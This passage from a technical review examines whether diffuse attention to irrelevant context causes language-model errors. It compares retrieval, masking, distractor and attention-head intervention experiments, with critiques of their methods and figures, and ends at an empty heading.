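Some measures of spread barely respond to diffuse leakage when a sink is present. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts correctness from Rényi entropy of order 2, which for one head is $-\ln\sum_j a_j^2$. Squaring makes the largest weights dominate the sum. In the earlier example, where a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest over 1,000 tokens, this entropy corresponds to fewer than 3 attended tokens, compared with 31 for ordinary entropy. Such a measure may predict errors well, but it can't be used to determine reliably whether irrelevant context took attention from the answer.

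### Detection and causation

A detector can also reduce hallucinations without correcting the attention it measures. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat generate eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that their detector, Lookback Lens, scored as most likely to be factual, and repeated this until the text was complete. The share of correct summaries rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, and accuracy on questions accompanied by documents rose from 71.2 to 74.2 percent.

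These gains don't show that too little attention to the context causes hallucination, because any accurate checker could have improved the output by rejecting bad candidates. A checker that used only the source and the candidate text, with no attention data, chose continuations equally well, scoring 59.0 percent on the summaries and 74.2 percent on the questions, though it was trained on about 731,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for the attention-based checker. The selection procedure also never changed how the model attended to a given text, so it doesn't test the third part of the leakage claim, that moving attention back to the answer removes errors.

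The second part also remains largely untested on factual questions. The lookback ratio measures too little attention to the supplied text, and the arithmetic experiment measured excess attention to a misleading passage. Van Dijk measured the spread of attention itself and found it more concentrated when answers were wrong, but did not correct for length. A direct test would use questions whose context states the answer, and compare attention precision in retrieval heads between right and wrong answers of similar difficulty and length. Trial-by-trial regressions of a model's loss on attention precision are closer to such a test, but they come from experiments in which the researchers also changed the text around the answer.

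## Experiments that change the text around the answer

Paired prompts keep the question and the evidence the same and change only the other text, so differences between questions can't explain a fall in accuracy. They don't show whether the change in text lowered accuracy through its effect on attention.

### Neutral and competing text in a retrieval task

Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in a context that ended by asking for the river's code. The measure was the probability that the model gave to the correct number. Each trial used the same statement and question in four contexts:

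- In the short context, there was no other text.
- In the neutral context, random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence surrounded the statement.
- In the competing context, the surrounding statements had the same form as the evidence and gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.
- In the masked context, the filler kept its place in the numbering of positions, but no later token could attend to it.

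The last three contexts had the same length, with the evidence in the same place. The loss is $\ln(p_{\text{short}}/p)$, where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability of the correct code in the short context and $p$ is its probability in another context. A loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

Neutral text did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the median loss never exceeded 0.006 and accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. With competing statements, accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21, and the median loss rose from 2.82 at 8,000 tokens to 4.76 at 32,000. A loss of 4.76 leaves less than 1 percent of the original probability. Liu tested four more open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, neutral text also caused almost no loss in three of them. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens, though its accuracy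 was still 0.91.

The neutral condition is strong evidence against diffuse leakage as a cause of errors in this task. Even if attention spread over the 32,000 irrelevant tokens, the model gave the right code.

The competing condition is harder to interpret because the nouns came from a short list, so some of the added statements gave the river a different code. The average number of these contradictions rose from 0.8 in contexts of 512 tokens to 50.5 in contexts of 32,768. The contradictions account for nearly all the harm. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Liu also inserted up to five statements about other nouns, and their number explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in loss.

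If a context gives the river's code as 4821 in one place and 7305 in another, and nothing in it shows which is right, then a model that answers 7305 has read the context correctly. The table compares the mean loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens with the loss it would have if it split its probability equally among all the codes given for the river.

| Contradictions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
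|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Loss with equal division | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 or more |

The measured losses are higher, but they could have occurred without the model favoring the wrong codes. If it picked one of two codes at random and gave that code 93 percent of the probability, its average loss would be $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.93 + \ln 0.07) = 1.37$, which equals the measured value. The accuracy of 0.11 to 0.21 comes from contexts with roughly a dozen to fifty contradictions, where even a perfect reader could only guess, so it is a poor estimate of how often competition makes models hallucinate.

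### Attention precision as a predictor of the loss

In the same trials, Liu measured attention precision in the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short context. Across models, these heads' average precision was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short context and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing statements. Liu then fitted the loss to $\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the precision, and separately to the logarithm of the context's length. The last column below gives the extra loss when precision halves, calculated from the slope of the first fit.

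| Model | Trials | Variation explained by precision | Variation explained by length | Extra loss when precision halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 1.54 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.16 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 1.91 |

These fits cover contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, precision still explained about a third of the variation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2 to 3 percent. Precision also predicted the loss among trials with the same length and depth of evidence.

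If the probability of the right answer were proportional to precision, halving precision would add 0.69 to the loss. The loss rose by more than that in every model. A threshold like Qwen2.5-1.5B's, which is about 0.35, would produce this pattern.

These 126,473 trials are the best evidence that low attention precision accompanies errors, because every question has the same simple form. But the relation depends almost entirely on contradictions in the context. Without a contradiction, precision explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation, perhaps partly because the losses were so small that there was little variation to explain.

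A contradiction takes attention away from the evidence and also adds a second code that answers the question equally well. Either change could lower the probability of the first code. Liu found that, after accounting for precision, the number of contradictions explained at most 4 percentage points more of the variation. We would expect this result if contradictions did harm by drawing attention away from the evidence, but also if the ambiguity did the harm and attention to the evidence simply fell with each additional code in the context.

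This evidence comes from one synthetic task and small models, and Liu treats it as predictive rather than causal. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the study can't show what effect thousands of similar but compatible statements would have.

### Competition between natural passages

Passages can harm a model's answers to ordinary questions without contradicting the evidence. Gao and colleagues filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with Wikipedia passages and varied the proportion that were on the question's topic. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove any on-topic passage that stated the answer. They kept the total context length constant by filling the rest with either repeated filler or random passages.

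Accuracy fell fastest when the first on-topic passages replaced filler. With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, replacing the first tenth of the filler caused 58 percent of the total decline. It would have caused 10 percent if every on-topic passage did equal harm. The precision formula predicts this pattern, in which accuracy falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tried to restore accuracy without shortening the context. They gave two small models 20 passages of about 50 words each from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the passages without the answer that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the control, they replaced 15 of these 19 with passages that ranked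 far lower. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the answer exactly.

| Context | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passage only | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| With 19 high-ranked passages | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| With 4 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked passages | 30.5 | 26.5 |

The replacement restored 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. Qwen2.5-1.5B regained 4.5 of 29.5 points, which could be due to chance, and its exact-match score didn't improve with 80-word passages. Most of the loss may have come from the number of passages rather than their content, or from the four strong competitors that remained in the control. Those four made up about a fifth of the distractors, which could be enough to cause most of the loss, given the results of Gao and colleagues. A control without any high-ranked passages would separate the two explanations better.

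Exact matching also exaggerates the number of factual errors, because it counts a right answer with extra words around it as wrong. With 19 high-ranked passages, only 24.5 percent of Phi-2's outputs matched the right answer exactly, but 70 percent contained it.

Gao and colleagues also found evidence that irrelevant text does harm. They began with a context of 131,000 tokens, 20 percent from on-topic passages and 80 percent from random ones, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens remained. Accuracy rose even though about 26,000 tokens of competing on-topic text stayed in the context throughout. Down to 47,000 tokens, it rose by almost as much as in a parallel experiment that removed on-topic passages from a mostly on-topic context. Removing on-topic text gave a clear advantage only when almost none of it remained.

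Removing random passages raised accuracy, as expected if leakage is diffuse. In Liu's task, by contrast, the filler was harmless. Wikipedia passages contain names and dates, so they may attract more attention than random numbers or a repeated sentence. The context was also four times as long as Liu's longest. But removing passages also brings the evidence closer to the question on average, which could raise accuracy without any change in leakage.

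### Random documents that raised accuracy

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages sometimes improved accuracy. When the random passages came first and the gold document came directly before the question, MPT-7B's accuracy rose from 21 to 29 percent. Llama2's accuracy fell from 56 to 49 percent with one random passage, but reached 59 percent with fourteen. Falcon-7B only got worse. When the gold document came first and fourteen random passages separated it from the question, Llama2's accuracy fell to 35 percent.

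The gains were larger when a search system chose the documents, some of which did not contain the answer. With four retrieved documents, adding 15 random Wikipedia passages raised Llama2's accuracy from 19 to 25 percent. Adding Reddit posts instead raised it to 28 percent, and adding strings of random words raised it to 26 percent.

If diffuse leakage were a major cause of errors, adding irrelevant text should not improve answers. Cuconasu and colleagues also found that attention entropy tripled when they added random documents to the gold one. They suggested that attention may have been too concentrated without the random documents, a condition other researchers had linked to degenerate output, but did not claim to have settled the matter. The larger number of tokens probably explains some of the increase in entropy.

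The better explanation for the gains from adding random documents is that the original prompt and output limit held the models back most when they had few documents. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gains under the original settings and found that storing the models' parameters at low numerical precision had not caused them. The problem was clearest in Llama3-8B, whose accuracy was 15 percent with only the gold document and 69 percent with twelve random documents added. With the gold document alone, 73.6 percent of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instructions, and nearly all of those outputs were counted as wrong.

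Under the less restrictive prompt and longer output limit, the gain disappeared. Adding fourteen random passages lowered the accuracy of five models by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Llama3 fell from 87.0 to 85.1 percent and Qwen2.5-7B from 87.1 to 86.8 percent. With a second wording of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still gained about 2 points, so Mazuryk and colleagues could not rule out that random passages sometimes help.

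Other questions may be more sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), adding unneeded documents to five gold ones made Mistral's answers to ambiguous questions less accurate, for example lowering correctness from 50.7 to 43.0 percent. The size of the drop did not clearly depend on how closely the added documents resembled the question, as we would expect it to if only similar text competed for attention.

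### Errors with irrelevant text masked

The most direct challenge to the leakage explanation comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put filler between them, and masked the filler so that it received zero attention. The evidence and question kept the positions they would have had in a long prompt.

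The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of fifty named variables, GSM8K mathematics problems, MMLU multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval programming exercises. The table gives two open models' accuracy without filler and how many percentage points it fell with filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Loss with 7,500 masked tokens | Loss with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
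| Llama-3.1-8B, adding variables | 97.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.8 | 15.9 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, adding variables | 66.0 | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.8 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Attention can't have leaked onto the filler, so these losses must have another cause. Du and colleagues concluded that input length alone harms performance. However, they did not measure attention, so some of it may still have shifted from the evidence to the question or the attention sink. In the addition task, the other 47 variables also stayed visible, and any of them could have drawn attention away from the evidence.

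Du and colleagues argued that the models could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of essays as visible filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, yet it answered them much less accurately than it did without the essays. But they tested recitation in a separate run, so the result doesn't show that the model's attention reaches the relevant words while it is solving a problem.

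Liu replies that masking does not isolate the effect of length. With 32,000 tokens of numeric filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the code task fell by 46 points when the filler was masked but did not fall when it was visible. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions with no visible tokens. Such gaps never occur in training, so they may cause harm that ordinary long text would not.

The results of Du and colleagues fit this explanation. Llama lost 19.4 points on HumanEval and about 7 on GSM8K with 30,000 visible spaces as filler, but 50.0 and 19.6 points respectively with 30,000 masked tokens. If length were the only cause, hiding the filler should not have made the loss larger. Du and colleagues linked the decline to a bias in how models learn positions during training, so part of the dispute is whether to call this an effect of length.

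### Length and reasoning

The reply settles less about reasoning than about retrieval. Liu repeated the masked experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions and found similar losses. Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.3 to 17.7 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Liu also compared several kinds of filler on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
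| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% |

Neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points and masking lowered it by 5.2. Spaces lowered it by 23.1 points, although they had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Whitespace therefore isn't a neutral filler for this model, so it's a doubtful way to measure the effect of length. Liu didn't test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU, so we can't tell how much of the loss at 30,000 masked tokens came from the gap in positions.

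In one experiment, Du and colleagues put 30,000 spaces before the evidence and kept the evidence directly before the question, so the distance between the two was normal. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. However, the models could attend to the spaces, so attention could have leaked onto them, and the spaces may also have disrupted the models in other ways.

Neither study includes an experiment that uses a natural long text and guarantees that no attention leaks onto it, so the claim that length alone harms reasoning is plausible but unproven. Liu's finding that length barely affects performance is well supported for looking up a code, but for reasoning it rests on one small model and a fairly short context. The masked experiments do show that a model can fail on a problem it would otherwise solve, even when it can't attend to any of the filler.

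The effect may also be smaller in more capable models. With up to 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues reduced the losses by having the model copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The new prompt removes irrelevant text, competing text and long distances all at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them caused the errors.

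### Adding context in rounds

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, claim "causal evidence" that changes inside a model make hallucination more likely. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They first asked each question without added context, then added one snippet in each of 15 further rounds. They ran one series with relevant snippets and another with irrelevant ones. In every round, they tested six open models for hallucinations and measured how far the models' hidden states and attention had moved from the round without context.

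Reported hallucinations increased with the amount of added text. For Llama3.2-1B, the rate in the relevant series rose from 78 percent in round 1 to about 90 percent in round 15. In the irrelevant series, the rate soon reached 100 percent for every model. The internal measures also changed quickly at first, then levelled off after five to seven rounds.

The added text could have caused both the errors and the internal changes. Wei and colleagues never altered the hidden states or attention while keeping the prompt fixed, so their design can't show that the internal changes caused the errors.

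Their attention measurements also give little support to diffuse leakage, because attention had spread more widely in the series with fewer reported errors. By round 15, the attention entropy of Llama3-8B had risen by 1.46 in the relevant series, where the hallucination rate was 90 percent, and by 1.13 in the irrelevant series, where the rate was 100 percent. Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B had the same pattern.

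Wei and colleagues describe a point at which attention "locks" and errors become hard to correct. They identify it by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.69 and a rank correlation near zero between the original and later attention. The divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, is then almost at its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ (with natural logarithms). To compare prompts of different lengths, Wei and colleagues padded the shorter set of weights with near-zero values. Models from the same family, which divide text into the same tokens, had nearly identical rank correlations despite their different sizes. The correlation therefore seems to depend mainly on prompt length, not on what the model attended to.

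The hallucination rates also have problems. The detector flagged an answer if it failed any one of three tests. One test looked for names or numbers that weren't in the reference answers, so the detector could flag a correct answer for including an extra detail. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, as expected from only 50 questions. In rounds 7 and 15, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B had identical values on all ten text-quality and hallucination measures, which is very unlikely for two different models.

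The scored text also overlapped steadily less with the reference answers as the prompt grew. For Falcon3-7B, one measure of overlap fell from 0.120 to 0.018. This could happen if the scored text included the added snippets as well as the model's answer, which would also explain the identical values. The reported hallucination rates would then mostly reflect the snippets.

Even if the rates were reliable, the experiment would be a weak test of leakage. Wei and colleagues describe the irrelevant snippets in one place as misleading and in another as true but unrelated to the question, so the results can't distinguish competition from diffuse leakage. They also designed the relevant snippets not to give complete answers, so most prompts had no clear answer span from which attention could leak.

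## Experiments that change attention inside a trained model

An experimenter can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model's attention, which tests the third part of the leakage claim more directly. But most interventions change more than the attention weights, or take the added attention from somewhere other than the irrelevant text.

### Four kinds of intervention

Attention knockout usually sets the chosen tokens' scores to minus infinity before softmax. Softmax then redistributes their attention to the remaining tokens in proportion to the weights those tokens already had.

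Sharpening uses a softmax temperature $\tau$ below 1. This turns each weight $a_j$ into

$$\frac{a_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_i a_i^{1/\tau}},$$

which widens the lead of whichever token is ahead. A temperature above 1 flattens the attention instead.

Steering raises the attention weights of tokens that the experimenter or a trained program picks. One version, split softmax, changes a span's total attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^{r}$, with $r$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that all the weights still sum to 1.

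The table applies these three interventions to the invented head from earlier, treating each entry as a single token.

| | Sink | Answer | Distractor | Question and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Distractor blocked | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Sharpened, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Steered to the answer, $r = 0.3$ | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

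Sharpening reduces this head's attention to the answer because the attention sink already had more weight than the answer. Blocking the distractor increases the answer's weight only slightly, and only steering increases it substantially.

The fourth intervention, replacement, takes the outputs of some heads from a clean run without the distracting text and inserts them into the run with that text. It can show that a head's output mattered, but not that the head attended to the wrong tokens. Switching a head off by setting its whole output to zero has the same limitation.

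### Contextual entrainment

Language models are more likely to output a word merely because it appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment and found it in all five models they tested. They asked for simple facts, such as which continent Greece is on, and put an unrelated sentence or a single random word before the question. Words in the added text that normally had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 became 10 to 100 times as likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia".

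A single word can produce the effect, so attention doesn't have to spread over a long context. Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for it in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each of the model's 1,024 heads an on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the training turned off 36 heads. The table shows average results on test prompts.

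| | All heads on, no distracting text | All heads on, distracting text | 36 heads off, no distracting text | 36 heads off, distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed nearly all of the distracting word's gain and hardly changed the right answer's logit. But the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so there were almost no errors to correct. The experiment explains how a word from the context gains probability, but does not show how often that produces a wrong answer.

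It also doesn't test attention weights, because it removed everything the heads contributed. Some of that contribution had other uses, since accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by up to 3 points without it. On prompts about the outer color of fruit with no distracting text, the original and edited models differed by 46 points in how often the right answer was among their top three words.

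Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They tested 19 kinds of relation, including objects' materials and parts, by adding a distracting sentence before each prompt, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept the cases where Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer (here, Beijing) to the distractor (Tokyo) without the added sentence, and where adding it reduced that preference by at least 0.5 logits. About three quarters of the test prompts qualified.

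Recovery is the fraction of the lost preference that switching off heads restores, so a recovery of 1 undoes the distraction exactly. Switching off 80 heads selected on all the relations together gave an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for 80 heads selected separately for each relation. Switching off random heads had an effect near zero or a harmful one. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches, and switching off the shared set did less damage to ordinary questions than switching off the separately selected sets. Part of the copying mechanism therefore serves many kinds of fact, although heads specific to one relation or family of relations also contribute. Zheng and Shi replicated the main experiments in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

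A recovery of 1.46 means that the edited model favored the right answer more strongly than the original model did without a distractor. Because the edit did more than undo the harm, the size of its effect is a poor estimate of how much harm the heads had caused.

### The intrusion pathway

Copying raises the logit of a distracting word, but it doesn't explain why the right answer's logit falls. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, a remark about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" without mentioning another capital. They traced this drop in five models, using prompts that began with either a short unrelated sentence or an unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens.

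They first checked whether the model had lost the fact. In a transformer, the feed-forward parts add associated information to the vector at a word such as "Germany". The unrelated text left this information effectively unchanged, though the feed-forward parts also added associations to words in that text, such as "Computers".

Kukreja and colleagues next found heads that copy words from the unrelated text to the last position, where the model produces its answer. When they replaced the value at one word while holding the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted toward the new word. Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to words that could answer the question. These heads gave only about 1 percent of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19 to 27 percent to a stated answer. The researchers had chosen them for attending more to answers than to unrelated text, which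 partly explains the difference.

They then blocked attention from the last position to the unrelated text in every attention head in the middle third of the layers, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. In a separate experiment, they left the text visible and replaced the same heads' outputs at the last position with outputs from the clean run. The table shows how much each text changed the logit and how much of the drop the replacement recovered.

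| Model | Change from a short sentence | Recovered | Change from a paragraph | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | 61% | −1.88 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | 57% | −1.57 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | 90% | −1.23 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | 41% | −1.72 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | no loss to recover | −0.48 | −6% |

The range of 41 to 90 percent that Kukreja and colleagues report therefore holds for four of the five models. In Llama, the replacement recovered about 0.9 logits after a short sentence and 1.0 after a paragraph. Blocking attention recovered less than a fifth as much.

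The two results are compatible because unrelated text can also affect the answer indirectly. Words of the question, such as "Germany" and "capital", can attend to it in early layers, which changes their vectors before a head in the middle layers attends to them. The vector at the last position also changes, which alters the queries that determine where the head attends. Blocking one direct route in the middle layers leaves these changes in place, while inserting the clean outputs removes all their effects on the heads.

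However, the replacement also removes the effect of helpful text. When the added text stated the right answer, inserting the outputs from the run without it removed 45 to 87 percent of the benefit in the same four models. The replacement also doesn't show where the damage starts. Replacing both attention and feed-forward outputs in a similar way recovered at most 12 percent in the first third of these models' layers and 69 to 115 percent in the last third. Later outputs reflect all earlier damage, so restoring them would recover more wherever the damage began.

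### Dilution in the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then searched all layers for heads that attended to the unrelated text and contributed less to the right answer than in the clean run. They called these intrusion heads. Seventeen of the top 20 in Llama were in the last third of the layers, and none was among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues had selected for capital cities.

They split each head's output at the last position into two parts, $o = P + U$, where $P$ comes from the unrelated text and $U$ from everything else. $P$ promoted the distracting words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer fell mostly because $U$ became weaker. In GPT-2 XL, it fell by 2.95 after a short sentence, and $P$ accounted for only 0.04 of that.

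Leakage would weaken $U$, because if the unrelated text takes a share $a$ of a head's attention, only $1-a$ remains for the question. But $U$ could also weaken because the vectors of the question's words have changed, or because the head now divides its attention differently among those words.

One experiment separates these possibilities. Kukreja and colleagues multiplied $U$ by $1/(1-a)$, which returns the lost share to the other tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive, and left $P$ unchanged. If a head gives 0.25 of its attention to the unrelated text, this makes $U$ a third larger. They did this for 20 intrusion heads per model, after excluding the strongest retrieval heads. With a paragraph of unrelated text, the probability of the right answer rose by about 15 percent of its previous value in GPT-2 XL. It rose by less than 4 percent in Mistral, Qwen and Pythia, and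 fell slightly in Llama. Lost attention share therefore explains little of the harm that passes through these heads, except perhaps in GPT-2 XL.

### Masking heads on four tasks

The largest recoveries come from questions with longer contexts. Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads in each of four models, roughly 1 percent of the heads, and blocked their attention from the last position to the context. They selected the heads on fact prompts and used the same ones for every task. GSM-DC and GSM-IC add irrelevant statements to arithmetic problems, HotpotQA adds paragraphs that don't support the answer, and PubMedQA adds irrelevant abstracts to a medical question. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy each intervention recovered.

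| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Whole vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Mean | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

Masking twenty heads helped less than masking ten, probably because the larger set included heads that also read the evidence.

The last column comes from replacing the entire residual vector at the last position with the one from the clean run, at every step of the answer. The replacement happened with only two layers left to run, after most of the computation that determines the next token. The 97.6 percent recovery shows that almost all the damage is present at that position by then, but it gives very little information about how the damage got there.

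The 57 percent figure is uncertain because, in the detailed results for PubMedQA, masking ten heads recovered 45 percent instead of 63, which would lower the mean to about 52. The benefit also varied a lot with the number of added passages. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68 percent to 18 with eight extra paragraphs, and the mask raised it to 47. With four extra paragraphs, accuracy was 44 percent with or without the mask.

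The same ten-head mask had almost no effect on the fact prompts. In Llama, it raised the right answer's logit by 0.009 when the unrelated text was a short sentence and by 0.015 when it was a paragraph, around 1 percent of the drop that text had caused. Yet the mask recovered about half of the accuracy lost to distractors in the four tasks. One possible reason is that the added statements and passages in those tasks resemble the evidence, so the heads' direct attention to them matters more. Another is that small changes in logits can decide close choices, especially over the many tokens of a written solution. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

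Direct attention to irrelevant text therefore explains little of the harm from unrelated sentences, but it may account for around half of the accuracy lost to distractors that resemble the task. The mask both removes the distracting content and returns attention to other tokens, so the recovered accuracy doesn't measure the effect of lost attention alone. Masking also requires knowing which tokens to block. When a prompt contained both helpful and unrelated text, masking both lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

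### Attention and interference in a memory task

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared lost attention with interference from distracting content in 15 models, using the N-back task from psychology. The model reads a sequence of letters and must report whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In the sequence r, k, t, r with $N = 2$, the right response to the last letter is "no match", because the letter two places back is k. The r three places back is a lure, a matching letter in the wrong place. The task tests memory for invented sequences rather than factual question answering, and no passage in the prompt states the answer.

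The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. With $N = 2$, they wrongly reported a match for a median of 79 percent of lures next to the target position, but for only 4 percent of other nonmatching letters. To explain these errors, Gong considered whether attention lands on a neighboring letter instead of the target, or reaches the target while content from other letters corrupts the decision.

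To test the first explanation, Gong measured attention in the five heads that mattered most for the task in each model. When a model missed a true match, these heads were usually attending to the target. They attended more to a neighboring letter than to the target in a median of only 16, 7 and 8 percent of misses for $N = 2$, 3 and 4. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, where attention was off the target in 68 percent of misses for $N = 2$ and 51 percent for $N = 3$. The five heads may be less representative in that model, because larger models spread the task over more heads.

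In 91 to 96 percent of errors on lures, by contrast, a neighboring letter, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this is normal for heads that search for a matching letter, and that the mistake is treating the lure as a match. The evidence is that a simple classifier could tell matches from lures almost perfectly from the residual stream, with a median AUROC of 1.00 for $N = 2$, while the models' own answers reached only 0.63. The residual stream therefore contained the information needed to tell them apart, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the model's later layers could have used it.

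Gong then changed the models' internal activity and measured their sensitivity ($d'$), which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling matching letters from nonmatching ones. A model that detects 81 percent of matches and wrongly reports a match for 23 percent of other letters has a $d'$ of about 1.6. If detections rise to 83 percent and false reports fall to 9 percent, $d'$ is about 2.3.

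| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads ($\tau = 0.67$) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads ($\tau = 2$) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of every earlier nontarget letter | +0.60 |
| Remove a random component of the same dimension | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter identity of the target | −1.54 |

Removing distracting content helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and $N$ that Gong could test. In Qwen2.5-14B with $N = 3$, it raised $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing the random component had no such effect, so the improvement depended on removing information about letters.

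The +0.05 and +0.60 results are hard to compare directly because sharpening changed three heads, while the removal changed the residual stream at every layer. In a broader test, Gong applied one temperature to every head. Sharpening was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases, and flattening was best in 19. More concentrated attention therefore doesn't generally help these models with this task.

The removal may also have changed attention, because heads compute their keys from the residual stream. A lure that has lost half of its letter identity matches the current letter less well, so it should attract less attention. The gain of 0.60 could come from the content being less corrupted, from attention moving away from lures, or from both. The gain is evidence that competing letters cause errors, but it doesn't show that they do so only after the model has attended to the target.

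Gong also trained small transformers on the task to find out when the precision of attention limits performance. A model with a single attention layer got worse as $N$ rose, with $d'$ falling from 2.67 at $N = 1$ to 2.15 at $N = 6$. With a second layer and a residual stream, $d'$ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2. The second layer lets a model copy the target letter to the current position and then compare the two letters there, without interference from the other letters. Results for a single attention layer may therefore be a poor guide to how a full language model behaves.

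### Steering attention to the answer document

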